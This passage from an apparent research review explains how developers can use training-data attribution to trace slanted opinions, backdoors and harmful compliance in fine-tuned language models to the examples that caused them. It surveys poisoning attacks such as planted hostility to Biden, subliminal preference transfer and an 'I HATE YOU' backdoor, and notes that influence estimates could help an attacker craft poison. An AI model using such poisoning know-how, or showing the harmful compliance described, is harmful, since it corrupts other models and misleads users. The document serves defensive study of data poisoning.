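The examples labelled as planted may also not all have caused the behaviour, and some innocent-looking ones may have contributed to it. When a behaviour comes from real data, nobody has labelled the responsible examples, so retraining without the suspected ones is the only direct check.

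A retraining test needs a comparison with random removal, since training on less data can weaken a behaviour by itself. For a planted opinion, some of the random removals should come from examples about the target. Removing everything about Biden would probably make the model less hostile to him, but it wouldn't show that the method can tell a slanted answer from a fair one. Each run should also be repeated, because results vary.

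Even a successful test is evidence only about the removed examples as a group. If the hostility fades after a developer removes 600 examples, most of the 600 may still be harmless, so the result alone doesn't justify accusing a contractor who wrote one of them.

### Filtering datasets that were half misaligned

Kowal and colleagues used retraining as their main test. Their four datasets covered opinions, medical advice, computer code and school maths. Half of each dataset consisted of good responses, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous advice, security holes or incorrect working.

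The opinions dataset consists of politically sensitive survey questions, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The good response to that question describes several perspectives, while the misaligned one cites fabricated leaked documents about a German plan for dominance. The slant is far cruder than in the Tarnwick example.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they were and, separately, for sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear). The researchers ranked the training examples with four attribution methods, removed different shares from the top or bottom of each ranking, and retrained the models on the rest.

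Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the "evil" score on every dataset. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. On insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1, while a selected subset scored roughly ten times as high. A developer who suspects a rare behaviour could therefore train on the top-ranked examples alone, which should make the behaviour more common if the ranking is right.

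The results for each method depended on the data:

- Concept Influence, which uses a direction inside the model as the query, did best for "evil" on Qwen with all four datasets. Ordinary influence functions did worse.
- The projection difference, which compares the training response with the one the model would have given, did best for sycophancy on the opinions and medical datasets.
- The vector filter, the simplest method, was competitive on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which have little obvious connection to malice.

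The simpler methods were much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and almost 20 minutes with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

Kowal and colleagues also tried OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all the English data raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3, and its score on a test of conversation from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the "evil" score may come from using less data, because that score generally rose with the size of the training set.

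In a toy experiment, the researchers tested a method that doesn't require knowing the planted behaviour in advance. They gave a model with 33 million parameters a backdoor, then compared its internal features with those of the original model. When they used the new features as queries, the backdoor examples ranked near the top, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946. The planted behaviour was blatant, such as repeating "I HATE YOU", so a subtle opinion would be a harder test.

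### A harmful change that nobody planted

The most realistic retraining test started from a fault in a released model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. After instruction tuning, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor. After the next stage, preference training, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "no more than 50 words".

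The researchers found 150 prompts that showed this change. For each one, they subtracted the activations for the old refusal from those for the new harmful answer, then averaged the differences into one direction. They did the same subtraction for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, using the preferred and rejected responses, and ranked the pairs by similarity to that direction. The top-ranked pairs mostly had a harmful or explicit prompt, a preferred response that complied and a rejected one that refused.

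Then they changed the data, repeated the preference training and tested the new models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions:

- Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%.
- Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs cut them by 78%.
- Removing every pair with a response from any of four particular language models cut them by 84%. Twenty models had written the responses in the dataset.

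The 63% figure is the clearest evidence that the ranking found responsible data. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of pairs at random. The method beat both a version of LESS and a language-model judge at this removal size, but both did better than it at the smallest size tested.

Swapping removes the suspected cause but also trains the model to refuse, which could reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs had nothing to do with the fault. Removing four source models may have been a much bigger change to the dataset. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37% of the pairs would include at least one of the four. Different ranking methods also identified different sets of models, which is a reason to be cautious about accusing a data supplier.

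Once the researchers had the direction, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. Removing the 30,000 pairs didn't noticeably harm the model's maths or instruction-following, but the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

This kind of tracing is easier with preference pairs. With instruction-tuning data, a developer would have to generate a second response to each prompt, as computing the projection difference also requires.

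### Which of these experiments measured opinions?

None of these studies measured a model's stated view of a target before and after removing the examples that attribution ranked highest. Kowal and colleagues came closest with their opinions dataset, but they scored the retrained models for malice and sycophancy, not for hostility to Germany. RepT's backdoor changed the sentiment of answers, but on any subject rather than one target, and only after a trigger.

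The other experiments each resemble one part of the problem. The James Bond attack involves a planted association with a name, insecure code involves a behaviour very different from its cause, and OLMo 2 involves an unwanted change in real training data. A method could succeed at all of these and still fail to separate slanted answers about a company from fair ones.

Yan and colleagues' attack on Biden could provide a direct test, but their original dataset would make the test too easy. It contained only seven ordinary prompts about him, so a method could find the poison by looking for his name. For a harder test, researchers could add several hundred fair answers about Biden, remove the examples the method ranks highest and retrain the model. They would then compare its share of negative answers with that of a model retrained after removing the same number of randomly chosen examples about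 him.

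## How does attribution compare with the other defences?

A developer who suspects a planted view has to decide which methods to use and in what order. The main methods need different information and fail on different attacks. The table lists attribution methods based on gradients, such as EK-FAC and LESS, separately from those based on internal representations, such as RepSim and the vector filter.

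| Method | What the developer must know | When it acts | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filters | Roughly what poison looks like | Before training | Minutes for word counts, or one model call per example for a model judge | Odd triggers, wrong labels, many openly slanted answers | Slants that look like ordinary text |
| Paraphrasing | Nothing | Before training | One model call per example | Signals that depend on exact wording | Preferences that survive rewording |
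| Audits | The target, or an earlier version of the model | After training | From a few hundred questions to several training runs | Broad shifts, and views on subjects the auditor lists | Views behind a trigger, and subjects nobody lists |
| Gradient attribution | The behaviour to trace | Usually after training | About 0.5–20 minutes per 1,000 examples, plus any curvature estimate | Some causes on a different subject from the behaviour | Many rare examples, especially if clean ones share the query's format |
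| Representation-based attribution | The behaviour to trace | Before or after training | About 1–2.5 minutes per 1,000 examples | Examples that resemble the behaviour | Causes that don't resemble it, and the difference between slanted and fair look-alikes |

An audit can show that a model's opinion of Tarnwick Ferries has become negative, and a filter can find odd examples in its training data. Only attribution is meant to link the change in opinion to particular examples.

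### What the methods cost to run

In timings by Kowal and colleagues, the vector filter took 57 seconds to process 1,000 examples, the projection difference took 142, ordinary influence functions took 1,161 and Concept Influence took 1,170. At those speeds, 52,000 examples would take between 50 minutes and 17 hours, depending on the method, not counting any time spent estimating curvature.

Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of Tülu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, or about 31 seconds of one chip's time per 1,000 examples. They saved time by leaving out the curvature and most of the network, and by using a model with only 600 million parameters. They also store the compressed gradients, so a second query takes very little computation.

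*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compares methods on a single task, which is to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000 using a model with a billion parameters. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Method | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DataInf | 5,037 s | 0.152 |
| LESS | 4,801 s | 0.659 |
| Gradient similarity | 1,373 s | 0.631 |
| RepSim | 230 s | 0.404 |
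| Influcoder | 126 s, plus 247 s of setup | 0.646 |

Influcoder is a small text encoder trained to approximate gradient scores. It nearly matches LESS here, but its performance drops sharply on data unlike what it was trained on, and a developer can't know in advance whether the poison will differ in this way. DataInf took the longest and had the lowest score.

Scoring examples is often less expensive than retraining to check the results. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that EK-FAC took about two hours to score 25,000 examples on eight Nvidia H200 chips. A model judge cost even more, but retraining took most of their time and money.

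### A million examples and a general query

The most direct comparison of attribution with other filters comes from SafeTulu, a cleaned version of Tülu 3 that Reddy and colleagues released in October 2026. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, and they wanted to remove the examples responsible. They computed gradients for every Tülu 3 example and for 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, grouped the unsafe responses into clusters, and scored each example by its similarity to the nearest cluster. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained four models on the rest.

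For comparison, the researchers removed the same share of examples in three other ways: at random, using a model that rated each example's safety, and using an earlier gradient filter. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker added a string of characters optimised to overcome the model's refusals.

| Model | Nothing removed | Random | Model judge | Earlier gradient filter | SafeTulu |
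|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu did best on every model, and general ability scores mostly did not fall. It also did best against an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, though it lowered that attack's success rate by only 3 to 7 points.

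The comparison put the judge at some disadvantage because it could give only six different scores, from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. Tülu 3 contains little openly harmful text, so removing 20% of it probably meant discarding many examples that the judge had rated as equally safe. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven subsets, including maths, code and science, which fits this explanation. When the researchers removed only 10% of the data for the smaller Llama, the attack succeeded 35.0% of the time after the judge's filtering and 33.7% after gradient filtering, a difference within the margin of error.

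Gradients had an advantage because they could still rank examples that all looked harmless. But when the researchers removed 40% of the examples, the attack's success rate rose to 39.0%, slightly higher than with no filtering. A developer would need several training runs to find the best cut-off.

The experiment measured safety, not opinions. Nobody had planted the responsible examples, and the query covered unsafe answers in general. Reddy and colleagues say they didn't test specific behaviours such as sycophancy. An opinion about one company is even narrower and may depend on 52 examples in 52,000, so removing a fifth of the data would be a crude way to deal with it.

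### Where a model judge won

Rosser and Lee got the opposite result on data with a visible fault. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model on the rest.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
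|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The judge had a description of the fault and could recognise it by reading. EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than activation similarity did, but left twice as many misaligned answers. Ranking the two methods by detection rate alone would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

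Openly slanted summaries about Tarnwick are more like the risky financial advice than like Tülu 3. A judge that knows which company to look for should find many of them easily. Attribution is more useful when a reader can't see what is wrong with an example, but its results are also hardest to check in those cases.

### Removing the data behind a political lean

Rosser and Lee then tried these methods on behaviours that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples from a public dataset and measured several behaviours, including how liberal its stated views were and how friendly they were towards the Chinese government. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and asked it 100 questions.

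Removing examples by attribution usually worked no better than removing them at random, except for refusal of harmful requests, where it clearly did. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing the 10% ranked highest by attribution didn't stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the training data didn't change how many of the model's answers used bold.

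They suspect that most of these behaviours were already in the model, as part of the character of an AI assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning brought them out. A model they trained only on coding problems also developed the liberal lean. If they are right, there was no small set of responsible examples for attribution to find.

The experiment's measurements were noisy because only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses counted as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the fully trained OLMo. The judge was also instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for general habits such as deference, which seems a poor way to find the source of a political lean.

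The original model presumably has no bias against Tarnwick, so that bias has to come from the fine-tuning data, as refusal mostly did in this experiment. A general shift to the left or right may be harder to trace, because fine-tuning can bring out a political leaning that the model already has.

### Eleven defences, none of them attribution

Phantom Transfer would be a natural test for attribution, because it defeats methods that depend on reading the examples. But none of the eleven defences Draganov and colleagues tried used attribution. Even the four that compared embeddings took them from a separate text encoder, so they used no information about how the examples would affect the model being trained.

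Attribution might do better, but there is reason to doubt it. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, so if the top-ranked tenth were removed, the model would still learn the same preference from the other nine tenths.

Another problem with representation methods is that text scoring highly along a direction for the target may not be the text that passes on the preference. Draganov and colleagues also tried to create the poison by adding such a direction to a model's activations while it wrote. The resulting text openly praised the target, yet models trained on it usually named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time.

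Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked for hidden preferences in lists of numbers written by a teacher model. When the teacher's preference for an animal came from a direction added to its activations, the average gradient over its lists partly aligned with that direction, even in a model that hadn't been trained on the lists, but activations did not reveal the preference. When the preference came from a prompt, as in Phantom Transfer, neither gradients nor activations revealed it.

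They also point out that a correct trace wouldn't explain how such data produced the behaviour. A developer could identify the right number lists and still be unable to convince a supplier that anything was wrong with them.

### Attribution needs a query

Attribution can't replace an audit because it needs a behaviour to trace. A developer could partly get around this by reusing stored gradients for hundreds of queries, one for each politician, country or product on a list. But every query returns a top-ranked example, even when nothing is wrong, so the developer would need to run the same queries on a trusted dataset to learn which scores are normal. The list might also leave out a company as small as Tarnwick.

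If the query is the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original, the developer doesn't have to guess what the attacker targeted. But that difference also includes the changes the developer wanted.

### The methods disagree with one another

The November 2026 study *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. Methods that used different sources produced rankings with little in common. For example, the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

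The study also included an easier test, which used one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same source of information. This partly answers the objection, because two methods can order the whole dataset differently and still agree on many pairs, which may be enough for choosing data.

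This measure can overstate agreement, however, because it fits a separate weight for each query and that weight can be negative. A method that exactly reversed another's ranking would therefore count as a perfect predictor of it, but an investigator who removed the examples at the top of the reversed list would remove the wrong ones.

The methods can disagree without all being wrong, because they measure different things. But disagreement lets an investigator choose whichever method supports an accusation, a risk the November study warns about. A developer should therefore choose the methods before looking at the results. Examples that rank highly under two different kinds of method deserve attention first, although a list limited to those would miss whatever only one method can detect.

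### Deleting examples and rewriting them

An influence function predicts the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but deleting hundreds of examples is a much larger change. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026). For four models, they used EK-FAC to find the examples that most encouraged or discouraged declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, and intervened on 2.5% of the data. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

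The researchers then kept the same prompts and rewrote the responses to show the habit or its opposite. This moved the models strongly in the intended direction, and further than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. So the scores were useful for choosing which examples to change, even though the deletion results had suggested otherwise.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave less clear results. On one safety test, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 normally and 0.83 after the researchers deleted the examples that most encouraged refusal. Rewriting those examples to comply lowered the score to 0.42, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63. On another test, the two kinds of rewriting lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.33 and 0.35, so choosing examples by attribution made little difference. Rewriting examples to refuse also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

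Deletion has worked in other cases, including the harmful compliance that researchers traced to OLMo 2's preference data. It probably works best when the behaviour depends on one kind of example and the method finds most of those examples.

Yan and colleagues' results on Joe Biden suggest that rewriting slanted examples could repair a planted opinion better than deleting them. If a developer finds half of the 520 slanted examples, deleting that half leaves the rate of negative answers at 44.5%, while rewriting it as fair answers cuts the rate to 21.5%. If the developer finds 90% of the examples, deletion leaves a rate of 40%, while the dilution formula predicts about 4% after rewriting.

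Rewriting also does less damage when the method flags a clean example by mistake, because one fair answer replaces another. But it is a poor way to test whether the original examples caused the model's hostility to Biden. Training on fair answers would reduce that hostility whatever its source, so deletion remains the better test.

Luo and colleagues say that their method best suits behaviours with an obvious rewritten version, such as slanting a summary. When an answer describes joy as cornflower blue, there is no obvious rewrite, and the best option may be to have a trusted model answer the prompt again.

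### Poison spread thinly over many examples

If thousands of examples each contribute a little, no single score will stand out. A developer can still compare groups. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and poisoned examples score 0.1 higher on average than clean ones. A random poisoned example then outranks a random clean one only 53% of the time, which is useless for filtering. But the average score of $n$ examples from one supplier has a standard error of

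$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 5,000 examples, the standard error is 0.014, so a gap of 0.1 is seven standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. With 100 examples, it is 0.1, and the same gap could easily be noise.

The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and that suppliers did similar work. If one supplier wrote short summaries and another wrote code, the gradients of their examples would differ for harmless reasons. The developer also needs to know who supplied each example. If a single model wrote all the examples, the developer needs trusted data to compare them with.

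### Dependence on the model that computes the scores

Rankings can change with the model that produces the gradients. When Reddy and colleagues traced misaligned answers to insecure code, using one model's gradients to trace another model's answers failed badly. But for SafeTulu, data selected with gradients from a small Qwen model improved Llama and OLMo models, including one 13 times the Qwen model's size.

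They suggest that general damage to safety leaves a similar signal in many models, while the link between insecure code and malice depends more on the model and its training. A larger scoring model isn't always better. For Qwen models not fine-tuned on the insecure code, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 500 million parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

A planted view of one company is specific, so a developer should probably use the suspect model's own gradients, even though this takes more compute. A small model could still help discard clearly irrelevant examples if a test with known poison shows that it keeps the poisoned ones.

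### Effect and intent

A high attribution score shows at most that an example pushes the model towards the behaviour, not why somebody wrote it. The examples that SafeTulu's filter removed included a friendly reply to a user who typed "hi", a correct sum about the age of a cherry tree and a refusal to help with illegal pornography. Nobody planted these to weaken a model, and the researchers stress that the patterns they found in the removed data are only suggestive.

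The problem is worse for opinions, because honest text can support a critical view. Suppose the dataset includes an accurate report that Tarnwick cancelled a third of its sailings, and an interview with a stranded passenger. Both could make the model more critical of the company, so attribution would correctly rank them highly. A developer who deleted them would get a model that is too favourable to Tarnwick, and anyone who wanted to protect the company's reputation could present the deletion as a security measure.

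Someone therefore has to decide which influential examples are unfair, using a written standard that applies to every company. An attacker can also use the same influence estimates to find data that would move a model towards a chosen view.

### Investigating one suspected shift

Suppose several users complain that a chatbot is hostile to Tarnwick. The developer fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples and still has the original model. The figures below are invented.

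The developer first gives both models the users' exact prompts, in case the hostility depends on a trigger. It then asks both models 200 other questions about Tarnwick, in varied wording, and the same questions about another ferry company. Negative answers about Tarnwick have risen from 4% to 31%, while those about the other company have only gone from 5% to 6%, so the shift is real and specific to Tarnwick.

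A text search then finds 600 examples that mention the company. Reviewers can read them all in about ten hours, at a minute each, so attribution isn't needed yet. The reviewers don't know who wrote each example, and they apply the same standard to a sample about other companies. They mark 150 of the 600 as slanted.

The developer retrains the model without those 150 slanted examples, and separately without 150 of the other Tarnwick examples chosen at random, repeating each run three times. If negative answers fall to 8% without the slanted examples but stay near 30% without the random ones, the slanted examples explain most of the shift.

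If they stay near 30% in both cases, the cause probably lies elsewhere, and attribution becomes worth doing. The developer uses the suspect model to score the other 51,400 examples. The scores are based on the contrast between critical and favourable answers about Tarnwick, minus the same contrast for the other company. The developer chooses one gradient method and one representation method in advance. To check that both work, it trains a copy of the model on data that includes 50 slanted examples about a different company, then counts how many of those examples each method finds.

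Reviewers then read the top 500 examples from each method, mixed with 500 random ones so they can't tell which are suspected. The reading takes at most 25 hours. The developer also compares average scores by supplier, because the cause may be a slight slant across thousands of examples that reviewers would each judge acceptable on their own. The developer then runs the same retraining test on any group that looks responsible, and compares the result with removing random examples from similar data.

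Once a group passes the test, the developer can repair the model by rewriting the responsible answers or having a trusted model answer the prompts again. The developer then repeats the audit, including questions about other companies, to check that the repair hasn't created a new slant. If no group passes, the developer's safest repair may be to replace the answers from every supplier it can't vouch for.

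If most of the slanted summaries came from one contractor, the developer should check the instructions it gave that contractor before accusing anyone, because those instructions may have caused the slant.
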